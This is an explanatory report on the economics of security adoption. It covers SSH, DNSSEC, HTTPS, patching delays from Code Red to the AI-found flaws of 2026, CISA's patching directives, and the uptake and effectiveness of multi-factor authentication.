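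SSH, a secure way of logging in to a distant computer, avoided most of this. It replaced older programs that sent passwords over the network in readable form. People mostly used these programs to reach their own organisation's machines, so a university that switched got nearly the full benefit at once, whatever other universities did. The new command worked much like the old one, and administrators, who were already worried about stolen passwords, could require it. SSH also kept a record of machines that had already proved their identity, which solved most of Bob's problem. Fax machines had spread similarly, when companies bought them to connect their own offices.

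A defence that succeeds inside organisations doesn't always spread beyond them. Companies used IPsec, a general system for encrypting internet traffic, to let their staff connect from home. Each company got what it needed from its own private link and had no reason to help strangers set up links with one another.

DNSSEC offered no such private benefit at the start. It protects the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. An attacker who forges a DNS entry can send visitors to a fake site. DNSSEC adds a chain of digital signatures in which the operator of the top level, called the root, vouches for .com, the operator of .com vouches for example.com, and example.com signs its own entries. A visitor's software can then reject a forgery, but only if every link in the chain exists and the software checks it. Site owners therefore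 gain little by signing until visitors' software checks signatures, and visitors gain little from checking until sites sign. Ozment and Schechter compared this to the early days of video recorders and rental shops.

There were other reasons to delay DNSSEC. By one estimate, signing could double or triple the bandwidth needed to serve the list of names under a domain such as .com. VeriSign, which ran .com, would probably have needed more memory for its 40 million names. It also sold website certificates, which two researchers thought DNSSEC might partly replace. Attackers had easier targets than the domain name system. Ozment and Schechter expected that government requirements for some users, free software, and useful extras that depended on DNSSEC would together be enough to spread it to those who would benefit, though they didn't know how fast.

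That forecast has not held up well so far. The root was signed in 2010 and .com in 2011, but most .com names are still unsigned. The first-adopter problem is probably not the only cause. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, also checks a site's identity, so visitors to a forged address will often see a certificate warning. DNSSEC therefore adds less protection as more sites use HTTPS.

HTTPS adoption was stalled in 2006. A certificate cost roughly $20 to almost $1,000 a year, encryption used computing power, and browsers still tried the unencrypted version of a site first. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, which spread it among shops and banks but not much further. Fewer than 300,000 certificates were in use, compared with 40 million domain names in .com alone.

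Two later changes gave site owners more reason to adopt HTTPS. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, began issuing free certificates in 2015, which cut the cost of adoption. In 2018 Google's Chrome browser began labelling every unencrypted page "not secure", which made it embarrassing not to adopt HTTPS, even for a site with no shop and no passwords to protect. Unlike the warnings that Herley criticised, the label required no action from visitors and put the pressure on site owners, who could fix the problem. HTTPS now carries the large majority of web browsing, but encryption also became cheaper to run over the same period, so these two changes don't account for all of the growth.

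### Economists who doubt that the market failed

Some economists think that externalities alone don't prove that the security market has failed. Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, accepts that externalities are everywhere in computer security, but argues that a market fails only when people don't make a trade that would leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

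His first reason is that people can sometimes bargain. The economist James Meade had used beekeepers and apple farmers as an example of market failure, since bees pollinate the orchards and the orchards feed the bees, and supposedly nobody pays for either. About twenty years later, Steven Cheung asked beekeepers and farmers and found that farmers routinely paid for pollination. Where bargaining is too difficult, a business may take over the problem. Private builders put up most of the lighthouses built in seventeenth-century Britain, even though it seemed impossible to charge for them, and a harbour that collected fees from ships had good reason to want one.

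Repeated dealings can have the same effect without any payment. Dourado cites interviews in which security staff at internet providers said they asked personal contacts at other providers to deal with infected machines and expected to return the favour. He worried that making providers legally liable for the damage would replace this cheap cooperation with lawsuits.

He also thought that the victim might sometimes be able to prevent the harm most cheaply. During the 2008 war with Russia, a Georgian newspaper under attack from a flood of traffic moved to Blogger, which runs on Google's much larger network. This is a good answer to Varian's example, because if the online shop could withstand the attack by paying $50,000 for better hosting, the owners of the home computers would be right not to spend $200,000 on antivirus software just to protect the shop.

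Dourado's most important argument is that a firm underspends on security, from society's point of view, only if spending more would help outsiders. In the worked example above, suppose that the outsiders lose their $4 million only if the attacker reaches a backup system, and that the first $100,000 of security blocks all access to it. The firm would spend $124,000 for its own sake, which already protects the outsiders fully. They would gain nothing more if it spent $400,000, so there is no underspending to correct. Dourado accepted that public utilities with regulated prices might spend too little. But he thought that other private owners of critical systems, such as banks, might already spend enough that spending more would not help outsiders, because a major attack would cost these owners enormous sums too.

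Dourado offered little direct evidence for this. He cited a survey in which 63% of financial firms had raised their security budgets in a year, and an estimate that firms in general spent too much on security. But a rising budget can still be too small, and he conceded that no one can tell whether spending is at the right level just by observing it. He also believed that firms' interest in protecting their own assets was enough to make them take commonsense steps such as updating server software. The WannaCry attack and the Change Healthcare break-in both exploited the lack of a basic precaution. Firms also make mistakes, so neither case proves that incentives were to blame, but both show that basic precautions are less automatic than he thought.

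The original worked example meets Dourado's definition of a market failure if the outsiders' risk falls along with the firm's. Raising security spending from $124,000 to $400,000 would cost the firm $153,000 overall and save the outsiders $494,000. If each of the 40,000 people paid the firm $5, it would collect $200,000 and everyone would be better off. But 40,000 strangers would have to find one another, agree to pay, and check that the firm had spent the money on security. Private bargaining works better when one large party can act for many small ones, as Visa and Mastercard did when they required HTTPS.

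Dourado answers that customers can choose firms that promise good security and sue if they break the promise. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper last updated in 2024, models a market in which clients can't see how much a firm spends on protecting them. Firms can try to signal that they spend more, but they still spend too little. A minimum standard, or a rule that moves the losses from clients to firms, raises spending to the best level possible under the model's constraints. The Council of Economic Advisers argued more broadly in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities may lead private firms to underinvest rationally. Neither source settles how large the shortfall is, and the Bank of Canada result depends on clients being unable to see the spending.

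Dourado's warning about remedies applies even where the shortfall is real. He expected that a tax credit for security would lead firms to relabel existing staff as security staff, and he asked which precautions a regulator would require if nobody could name one that was worth its cost but not already common. In the worked example, the right amount of $400,000 can be calculated only because a, v and L are known. If each dollar bought a tenth as much protection, the best spending for everyone would rise to about $581,000, while the firm acting alone would spend nothing.

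## Patching from the worms of 2001 to AI-found flaws in 2026

A patch has a release date, and the attack that exploits the flaw often has a known starting date, so researchers can count how many days the victims had to protect themselves.

| Attack | Fix released | Attack began | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 12 July 2001 | 24 |
| Slapper | 30 July 2002 | 13 September 2002 | 45 |
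| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 |
| Equifax break-in | 7 March 2017 | 13 May 2017 | 67 |

The first four were worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help. Code Red exploited Microsoft's web server software, and a version that appeared a week after the original infected about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Slammer reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes, too fast for owners to wait for an attack before patching. It exploited Microsoft's database software, which other companies had built into their products, and some victims didn't know they had it. The worm also infected unpatched machines at Microsoft.

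WannaCry also spread by itself, but it locked the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, although the health service's technology agency had sent warnings in March and April.

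Equifax, which keeps credit records on most American adults, required staff to install urgent patches within 48 hours. When the US government warned about a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites, Equifax staff emailed the warning to an outdated mailing list that left out the people responsible for the vulnerable site. A scan also failed to find the flaw. Intruders tested the site for the flaw on 10 March, three days after the fix came out, and began the main theft in May. They took the records of about 147 million people, most of whom had never chosen to deal with Equifax.

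Nobody at Equifax seems to have deliberately delayed the patch. Famous attacks are also a poor guide to how common delay is, because they leave out the flaws that everyone fixed in time.

### How administrators responded before and after a worm

*Security holes... Who cares?* (Rescorla, 2003) measured patching delay directly by following the same 891 web servers from the day a fix appeared. The servers used OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. On 30 July 2002, OpenSSL's developers announced a memory error that let an attacker take over the whole server, and released a fix the same day.

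Rescorla found the servers by searching Google for 10,000 dictionary words together with "https". He regularly sent each one a message with a value one byte too long. A repaired server rejected the message, and an unrepaired one accepted it without harm. Two administrators complained because the test looked like an attack, and he dropped their servers from the study.

He expected these administrators to be better than most at patching. They had chosen to run security software, the flaw was serious, and the main Linux suppliers had packaged the fix within about two days.

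| Time | Servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| One week after the fix | 77% or 80% (Rescorla gives both figures) |
| Two weeks | More than two-thirds |
| 27 days | 60% |
| 45 days, when the Slapper worm appeared | Almost 60% |
| Projected level after the worm | About a third |

Almost all the administrators who patched in response to the announcement did so within three weeks. A second wave of patching began when the Slapper worm appeared. Rescorla concluded that administrators fell into three groups of roughly equal size: those who patch when they hear of a flaw, those who patch when they hear of an attack, and those who do nothing.

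The second group is the most informative. The fix had been free for six weeks, and the worm changed the danger of going without it far more than the effort of installing it. Incentives changed while the technology stayed much the same, and adoption rose from about 40% towards two-thirds. Some administrators may not have heard of the flaw before the worm, but Rescorla doubted that this explained the whole difference, because the same channels announced both. The study covers one flaw in one kind of software.

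Incentives explain less about another of Rescorla's results. Administrators could have removed the danger by turning off an old version of the encryption protocol, which took a small change to a settings file and affected almost no visitors. Only five of the 891 servers consistently appeared to have it turned off. Rescorla thought most administrators did not know they could do this, since more than 90% of the suppliers' notices did not mention that only servers with the old version turned on were at risk.

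Small operators were also slower to fix their servers. After 27 days, 71% of the servers in the smallest groups, of one to four machines, were still vulnerable, compared with 15% of the 69 servers at the hosting company Verio. A hosting company can work out the repair once and apply it to many machines, so each repair takes less work. Slapper also turned infected servers into tools for flooding other sites with traffic, so the small operators' delay put others at risk.

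### When waiting makes sense

Rescorla considered it reasonable to wait for an attack before patching, because patches are sometimes faulty. The first repaired version of OpenSSL let attackers crash the server by sending it invalid data. Some people could not build the second, released nine days later, and the developers replaced it the next day. People who patched only after the worm got the good version straight away. Most of those who had patched early never updated again, and after 27 days fewer than 5% of the servers had the final version.

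In 2002 the security researcher Steve Beattie and colleagues tried to calculate the best time to patch. The chance that a patch contains an undiscovered fault falls as other people install it and report problems, while the chance of an attack rises. The best time to install it is when the expected harm from waiting another day exceeds the expected harm from a bad patch. From past patches, they estimated that this happens about 10 or 30 days after release. The calculation assumes that other people install the patch earlier. If every administrator waited ten days, nobody would find the faults in that time, and waiting would bring no benefit.

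An owner can also have less reason to patch when others have patched. Suppose 100 firms use the same program, and testing and installing a patch costs each of them $2,000. A worm spreads among unpatched firms, so each unpatched firm adds $50 to the expected loss of every unpatched firm, including itself. If nobody patches, each firm expects to lose $5,000, so patching is worthwhile. Once 60 firms have patched, the other 40 expect to lose only $2,000 each, which is what a patch costs, so none of them gains by patching.

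| Arrangement | Firms that patch | Cost of patching | Losses to the worm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody patches | 0 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Each firm decides for itself | 60 | $120,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| A rule makes everyone patch | 100 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Firms that patch get a $1,000 rebate | 80 | $160,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 |

Too few firms patch when the choice is left to them, because each ignores the risk it adds for the others. But a rule that forces every firm to patch does no better here, since the last 20 patches cost more than they save. The rebate does best. The table doesn't count it as a cost because it only moves money from whoever pays it to the firms. Patching is the reverse of the first-adopter problem, because each firm that patches makes the next one less keen to do so.

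In 2006 the economists Terrence August and Tunay Tunca analysed a fuller model, in which users value the software differently. Those who value it most patch, others use it unpatched, and the rest don't use it. They found that a rebate for users who patch was best for both society and the vendor when security risk and patching costs were both high. When either was low, it was best not to intervene. Compulsory patching did worse partly because it drove away users who barely valued the software. For free software, a tax on use was usually best, since there was no price to discourage the low-value users who would leave it unpatched.

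The results depend on the patch working and on the risk falling smoothly as more people install it. The second assumption may not hold for a worm like Slammer. If a worm can reach every vulnerable machine in ten minutes, an unpatched firm may suffer nearly as much damage when half the other firms have patched as when none have.

### Making patching cheaper and automatic

If patching is too much trouble for many users, one remedy is to make it easier. In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so that administrators could plan their testing instead of interrupting other work for each patch. But a fix that is ready early may now wait several weeks, and attackers know which day they can start comparing the old and new versions to find the flaws. Microsoft still releases urgent fixes between the monthly dates.

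Home users rarely test patches, and they gained more from automatic updates. Microsoft pushed Windows users towards them with a major update to Windows XP in 2004. Google's Chrome browser, released in 2008, updated itself without asking. In 2009, Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich found that 97% of active Chrome users had a new version three weeks after its release. The figure was 85% for Firefox, which asked its users first, and 24% for Opera, whose users had to download and install the new version themselves. Chrome's early users may have been unusually keen on new software, but the difference is so large that automatic updating probably explains much of it.

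Large organisations often turn off automatic updates so that they can test patches first. The outage of 19 July 2024 showed why they might want to. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not restart, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

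The update contained new instructions for recognising attacks, not a patch, and it caused the program to look for a 21st value in a list of 20. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but not these instructions, which went to everyone at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the machines, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers, and the company could have stopped there. CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases, which make some customers wait a few hours or days, far less than the 59 days that WannaCry's victims had to patch.

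### The federal deadlines of 2021

In November 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw on a new list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, by set deadlines. The order, *BOD 22-01*, requires reliable evidence that attackers are using a flaw before CISA lists it.

This was a change from the usual practice of ranking flaws by their theoretical severity. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021), attackers had publicly exploited only 4% of all recorded flaws. They were using 42% of those on the day the flaw became public, half within two days, and 75% within 28 days. An agency that patched everything within a month would therefore do much unnecessary work and still be late for most of the flaws that attackers exploited. Agencies got six months to fix flaws recorded before 2021 and two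 weeks for newer ones, according to MeriTalk's *CISA issues directive requiring feds to remediate known vulnerabilities*. They also had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

In *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (2023), CISA officials Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley reported early results showing that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies. It had fallen by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service. These organisations could see the list, but the order did not bind them.

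The difference between the two figures suggests that the deadlines had more effect than the list alone, even without penalties. But the comparison is loose because the two groups may have started from different levels. Federal agencies also had old flaws to clear, and clearing a backlog can produce a big one-time improvement. CISA was also judging its own policy.

Effects outside government are harder to isolate. CISA says that organisations in general fix listed flaws 3.5 times faster than other flaws. The figure seems to come from Bitsight, a company that scans other firms' systems from outside. Proteus Cyber's repost, *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 35 times faster than others* (the title omits the decimal point in 3.5), gives Bitsight's medians as 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for the rest. But attackers are already using the listed flaws, and some administrators, like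 Rescorla's second group, respond to attacks without any list, so the list may not explain the whole difference. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a survey of the research, concluded that there was still little data on what orders like this one achieve.

### Fixing and attacking speeds in the latest data

The most widely quoted recent figures come from the annual breach report by Verizon, the American telecoms company. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way attackers got in, for the first time in the report's 19 years. They accounted for 31% of breaches, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The median time to completely fix a listed flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of listed flaws,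 down from 38% the year before.

Organisations had not finished fixing most of the listed flaws, so the 43-day median must cover only the minority they did finish, and the true typical delay is longer. Other sources give widely different figures. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) gives a median of 1,668 days, more than four and a half years, for critical flaws, which is so much longer that it probably measures something different. It also reports faster repairs in regulated sectors such as health care and telecommunications, and suggests that regulation is the reason.

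Verizon's figures look less like growing neglect once the workload is considered. The typical organisation had about 50% more listed flaws to fix than the year before. If it had 100 in the first year and 150 in the second, then at the reported rates it would have fixed 38 and then 39. This is a rough estimate, because the typical organisation's workload and the overall rates may not match so neatly, but it suggests that organisations were patching about as much as before while the list grew. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), an account of the data from the scanning company Qualys, describes defenders as "running harder than ever, and still falling behind". Qualys supplied over a billion records for the analysis and sells tools for patching.

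Attackers' speed is harder to measure. The security researchers Charrier and Weiner studied 138 flaws that became public in 2023 and that attackers had exploited, and found an average time to exploit of five days. Attackers had used 97 of them as zero-days, before a fix was available, so prompt patching could not have stopped those attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) review this work in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* and warn that such averages are fragile. In one earlier study, the median time before someone published a way to exploit a flaw was 2 days, but the mean was 91.

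Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's national computer incident centre, tried to date the attack and the fix for 3,758 exploited flaws using public records. They found a dated fix for only 15.7% of them. Most of the attack dates were the dates a catalogue listed the flaw, and 1,041 fell on days when a catalogue added or imported a large batch. After they removed doubtful cases, the fix was recorded before the attack for 307 flaws, and a median of 7.6 days after it for 59. But many of the 307 attacks may have started long before a catalogue listed them, so these counts don't show how many victims could have protected themselves by patching.

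### AI-found flaws and the patching load

Verizon's data ends in October 2025, before the 2026 AI models that find flaws in bulk, so those models cannot have caused the slower patching. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers blamed organisations' struggle to keep up more than attackers' use of AI, though they expected newer models to make the problem worse.

In April 2026, Mozilla said that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic said the same month that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that more than 99% of them were still unpatched. Anthropic had an interest in making its model look powerful, and outsiders could not check the flaws it had not published. Mozilla's figure is stronger evidence because Mozilla had to write the fixes.

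Firefox updates itself, so those 271 repairs took up very little of its users' time. Patching takes more work where someone has to check each report or test each patch. In early 2026, the volunteers who maintain cURL, a free program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of inaccurate reports, many written with AI. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people for finding flaws in free software, also stopped accepting new reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes both closures to a backlog that the programmes could not work through. Accurate reports also create work, because maintainers have to write a repair and every organisation that uses the software then has another patch to install.

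AI can also help attackers work out from a patch how to exploit the flaw it fixes. This was one reason CISA issued a new order on 10 June 2026 to replace the one from 2021. CISA (2026) said that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react". The new order sorts flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reports that the worst flaws have a three-day deadline, which an agency can also meet by switching the system off or taking it off the internet. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, this deadline applies to flaws that meet all four criteria, but according to Federal News Network's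 *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), meeting three is enough.

The order also lets agencies postpone fixing many of the other flaws. When CISA examined the flaws at one agency, 1% needed fixing within three days and more than 60% could wait until the next system update. If organisations can install only a limited number of patches, as Verizon's figures suggest, setting priorities this way may help more than a shorter deadline for everything. But it depends on sorting the flaws correctly, and Equifax failed to find its vulnerable site even after a specific warning.

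Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA and was one of the three officials who reported the 2023 results, said he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could patch in three days. According to TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*, the Forrester analyst Erik Nost expected smaller agencies and companies to struggle because usually only large organisations have the staff to patch that fast. In Rescorla's sample, too, the smallest operators were the slowest to patch.

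## Multi-factor authentication to 2020: available, effective and mostly switched off

The idea behind MFA is older than the web. In 1981 Leslie Lamport, an American computer scientist, published a way of logging in with passwords that each work only once. It uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose Alice picks a secret number, applies the function to it 1,000 times, and gives her employer's server the result. To log in, she sends the result of applying it 999 times. The server applies the function once more and checks that the result matches the number it has stored. It then stores the number she sent, and next time she sends the result of 998 applications. An eavesdropper who copies one password can't work out the next, because that would mean reversing the function.

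Alice still had only one secret, and anyone who stole it could log in as her. Hardware tokens meant that a thief needed a second thing as well. In the 1980s the American company Security Dynamics began selling SecurID, a pocket-sized device that displayed a new code every minute. The server held the device's secret and a clock, so it could calculate the same code. Employees had to type both the code and a PIN to log in. Firms bought tokens mainly for staff who logged in from outside, because each one cost money and someone had to hand it out and replace it when it broke or went missing.

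Mobile phones removed most of that cost. In February 2011 Google offered everyone with a Google account a free second login step, in which the user typed a code from a text message, phone call or app after the password. *Two-factor Authentication* (Petsas, Tsirantonakis and colleagues, 2015) collected official announcements and found three services that introduced MFA in 2011 and 19 in 2014. By 2019 nearly all service providers supported it, usually without charge, according to *Using Multi-Factor Authentication Blocks 99.9% of Account Takeover Attacks* (2019), a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw.

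### How many people switched it on

Google had said that millions of accounts used its second step, but not what share of the total that was. Petsas and colleagues at the Greek research centre FORTH found a way to measure the share from outside. When someone claimed to have forgotten a password, Google's help page showed a different message if the account had MFA. In September 2014 a list of almost 5 million Gmail addresses had leaked onto a web forum. The researchers wrote a program that picked addresses from this list at random, went through the help pages, and stopped before Google would alert the owner. They made at most 1,800 requests a day to avoid burdening the site.

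Petsas and colleagues checked 101,047 valid accounts and found that 6,455 of them, or 6.4%, had MFA. They expected this to overstate the true rate, because Google had urged people on the leaked list to turn MFA on. But the list probably included accounts that their owners no longer used, which would lower the figure.

| Period | Share using MFA | Who or what the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 to January 2015 | 6.4% | Gmail accounts from a leaked list, checked from outside |
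| 2017 | About 28% | Americans who told a survey that they used MFA |
| January 2018 | Under 10% | Active Google accounts, from Google's own records |
| July to December 2020 | 2.3% | Active Twitter accounts, from Twitter's own records |

Google engineer Grzegorz Milka gave the January 2018 figure at a security conference, according to Dark Reading's *Less than 10% of Gmail Users Employ Two-Factor Authentication* (2018). The Twitter figure, which WeLiveSecurity (2021) took from the company's transparency report, may be lower partly because an email account matters more to its owner than a Twitter account does, since a thief who controls someone's email can reset their other passwords.

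*How to Get More Internet Users to Enable 2FA on Their Accounts* (Okta, 2018) includes the survey, which was by the security company Duo. The survey doesn't contradict the account figures, because someone with 25 accounts who uses MFA only to log in at work counts as a user in a survey but has it on 4% of their accounts.

About 80% of Twitter's few MFA users used text messages, the weakest kind, while 31% used an app and 0.5% used a security key, according to Digital Rights Monitor (some used more than one). About one Twitter account in 8,700 therefore had a security key. The share of accounts using MFA also grew slowly, reaching 2.6% in the second half of 2021, according to X's *Account Security*, a page published under the company's later name. If the share kept rising by 0.3 points a year, it would take almost 160 years to reach half of all accounts.

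### How well it worked

The best evidence from this period comes from Google, which asks for extra proof of identity when a login looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new country. These login challenges often ask for the same proof as MFA, but MFA asks for it even when nothing looks wrong. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) matched records of stolen passwords with logins from February to May 2018 and counted how often hijackers got past each challenge.

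| Challenge | Automated bots stopped | Phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap a prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Type a code from a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Type a code sent to a backup email account | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Give the recovery email address | 73% | 68% | 79% (very few cases) |
| Give the registered phone number | 100% (few cases) | 26% | 50% (few cases) |
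| Give the place of the last login | 100% (very few cases) | 10% | Too few cases |

Questions about the user did badly against phishing because a fake login page can ask the victim the same questions. The page can also ask for a text-message code, but the attacker must use the code before it expires. Prompts probably did better because, unlike a six-digit code, they show the type of device and the location of the person trying to log in. A user in Ohio therefore has a reason to refuse a request from a computer in another country.

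Security keys stopped every attack in the sample, including two targeted ones, but few of the accounts had them. The perfect scores against bots also need caution, because Doerfler and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the attacker failed to answer the login challenge, and some bots may only have been checking whether the password worked. Thomas and Moscicki (2019) estimate in *New research*, Google's own summary of the work, that one user in a million faces targeted attackers, some of whom charge about $750 to break into an account.

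The better-known figure is Microsoft's. Its *One simple action you can take to prevent 99.9 percent of attacks* (2019) says that MFA can block over 99.9% of attempts to take over an account, but doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. Alex Weinert, who led the company's work on identity security, told users that an account with MFA was more than 99.9% less likely to be compromised. A third version, from a 2020 conference, was that 99.9% of compromised accounts didn't have MFA.

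The third claim is weaker than it sounds. If 10% of accounts had MFA and it did nothing, 90% of compromised accounts would still lack it. If 99.9% of compromised accounts lacked MFA at the same 10% adoption, accounts with MFA would be about 99.1% less likely to be compromised, which leaves nine times as much risk as a 99.9% reduction would.

The second claim compares two groups of people who differ in more than their use of MFA. Suppose that 0.2% of careful users have a password stolen each year, compared with 2% of careless users, and that only the careful ones turn on MFA. If MFA stops 90% of break-ins, thieves will get into 0.02% of the accounts with MFA and 2% of the accounts without it. That is a 99% difference, although MFA itself stops only 90% of break-ins. The comparison could also understate MFA's effect, since a company may put MFA first on the accounts that attackers most want.

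Microsoft researchers later tested the claim more carefully. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts from April to September 2022. Specialists examined a sample of accounts with suspicious activity, and the researchers used the results to estimate how many accounts attackers had broken into overall. They put it at 0.0079% of accounts with MFA and 1.0071% of those without, a difference of 99.2%. (They also reported that over 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, but on the same estimates so did about 99% of accounts without it.)

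A smaller test in the same study deals with the main bias. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with MFA whose leaked passwords attackers had definitely tried to use. Since every attacker in this group had the password, the owner's care with it no longer mattered. MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks. The 1.4% failure rate is very low, but about 14 times the 0.1% implied by the 99.9% claim. Text messages failed about 70% more often than Microsoft's app. The overall result is close to Google's 96% for text messages against phishing. Both companies were measuring their own products, but both found that MFA stops the great majority of attacks that begin with a stolen password.

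### Why most people left it off

Passwords are very easy for a website to run. Bonneau, Herley and colleagues, in *The Quest to Replace Passwords*, a 2012 paper, compared them with 35 replacements, including hardware tokens, phone codes and fingerprints. They listed 25 benefits that an ideal system would have, of which eight concerned ease of use, eleven security, and six ease of deployment. A system that is easy to deploy has these six features:

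- People with disabilities can use it if they can use passwords.
- It costs almost nothing per user.
- It works with a website's existing login system.
- It works in an ordinary browser.
- Many organisations already use it on a large scale.
- Nobody has to pay for the right to use it.

Passwords have all six, and none of the 35 replacements had all six. Many of the replacements were more secure, but they cost more to deploy or were harder to use. For example, if a website has a million users who each log in 20 times a month, sending a one-cent text message for every login costs $200,000 a month, which a start-up that earns nothing from its users can't afford. Checking passwords costs almost nothing.

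The comparison favours passwords in one respect, because a system that has to work with existing password software is bound to struggle against them. But replacing that software is a real cost for the website. Bonneau and colleagues also warned against adding up the benefits, since their importance depends on the purpose. Websites will probably give the cost of deploying MFA too much weight, because they pay it while most of the benefit goes to users (an externality). Gardner (2026), reporting an award to Bonneau and colleagues' paper for its lasting influence, lists deployment cost, compatibility and users' dislike of carrying a device as problems that alternatives to passwords still face.

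MFA also took up users' time. In one study of telephone banking that Petsas and colleagues cite, a second factor added about 20 seconds to each login. At one login a day, that is two hours a year, far more than the six minutes the average user stood to lose in Herley's example. But Google let users skip the code for 30 days on a computer they trusted, which cut the time to about four minutes a year. People who turned MFA on also seemed to find it bearable. When Petsas and colleagues rechecked 6,225 accounts that had it, fewer than 2% had turned it off. The extra login time is an ordinary burden that no change in incentives would remove.

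Being locked out is a bigger worry. When Google experimentally challenged a sample of its users, 38% didn't have their phone with them, according to Thomas and Moscicki. But many of those people had never signed up for MFA and weren't expecting the request. Among people who had signed up, 88% got into their accounts in the same session, compared with 90% of people using only a password. Within a week, 98% of the MFA users and 96% of the password-only users had got in. People who choose MFA are probably better prepared than average, so a provider that forced it on everyone could expect worse results.

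Milka said Google had not made MFA compulsory because of "usability" (The Washington Times, 2018), and asked how many people it would drive away by doing so. Helping people who have lost their phones is an ordinary cost, but losing users to rivals is closer to a first-adopter problem. If Google alone required MFA, people who disliked it could move to another email service. If every large service required it, none of them would offer an easier login.

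Who paid for the losses mattered too. American banks generally refunded stolen money, so they had more reason than their customers to want extra security steps. An email provider loses little when a thief takes over an account, though the owner loses her messages and her friends may lose money to a scam sent in her name. Petsas and colleagues noted in 2015 that MFA was already widely used in online banking, while most email and social media services left it optional. This fits Anderson's argument that whoever pays for fraud works to prevent it, although bank accounts are also more tempting targets and regulators had been pressing banks to do more.

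Businesses sometimes had to pay extra for MFA. Many products included a basic version, but Microsoft, for example, charged around $6 per user per month for a licence that let administrators decide when to ask for a second factor, or about $7,200 a year for a firm with 100 staff. Vendors also commonly reserved single sign-on, which lets a firm put its own MFA in front of someone else's software, for their most expensive plans. Supplying these features to one more customer costs the vendor very little, so the price mostly reflects what customers will pay. This is a problem of market power, and it is worse when switching vendors is expensive. Hidden quality adds to the problem, because buyers comparing the prices of two basic plans may not notice what the plans leave out.

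The last reason is that many users didn't see what they would gain. After the journalist Mat Honan wrote in 2012 about how hackers had taken over his accounts, nearly 250,000 Google accounts added MFA in two days. These users seem similar to the administrators in Rescorla's study who patched only after the worm appeared, but their number was equal to only about 0.06% of the 425 million people using Gmail at the time. Even among users who had recovered a hijacked Gmail account, only 3.1% turned on MFA, according to a Google and University of California study cited in Duo's *Two-Step Verification or Two Factor*.

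These people had just been hacked, so ignorance of the risk can't explain that number. They may have thought a new password solved the problem, or they may have lost little because Google gave the account back. MFA also added less for Gmail users than its success rate suggests, because Google already ran automatic checks on every account. Doerfler and colleagues found that these checks stopped over 99.99% of automated attacks and 92% of phishing. If phishers tried to enter 1,000 accounts without MFA, they would get into about 80. If prompts then stopped 99% of attacks, they would get into about 10, so MFA would save about 70 accounts instead of 990. Users of a small website with no such checks would gain far more from MFA, but small websites were also the least able to pay for it.

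## What moved multi-factor authentication, 2019 to 2026

By 2019 most large online services offered MFA free, but most of their users had not turned it on. After that, governments, software companies and insurers relied less on persuasion. Some required MFA by law, some turned it on for their customers, and some refused to do business with anyone who lacked it.

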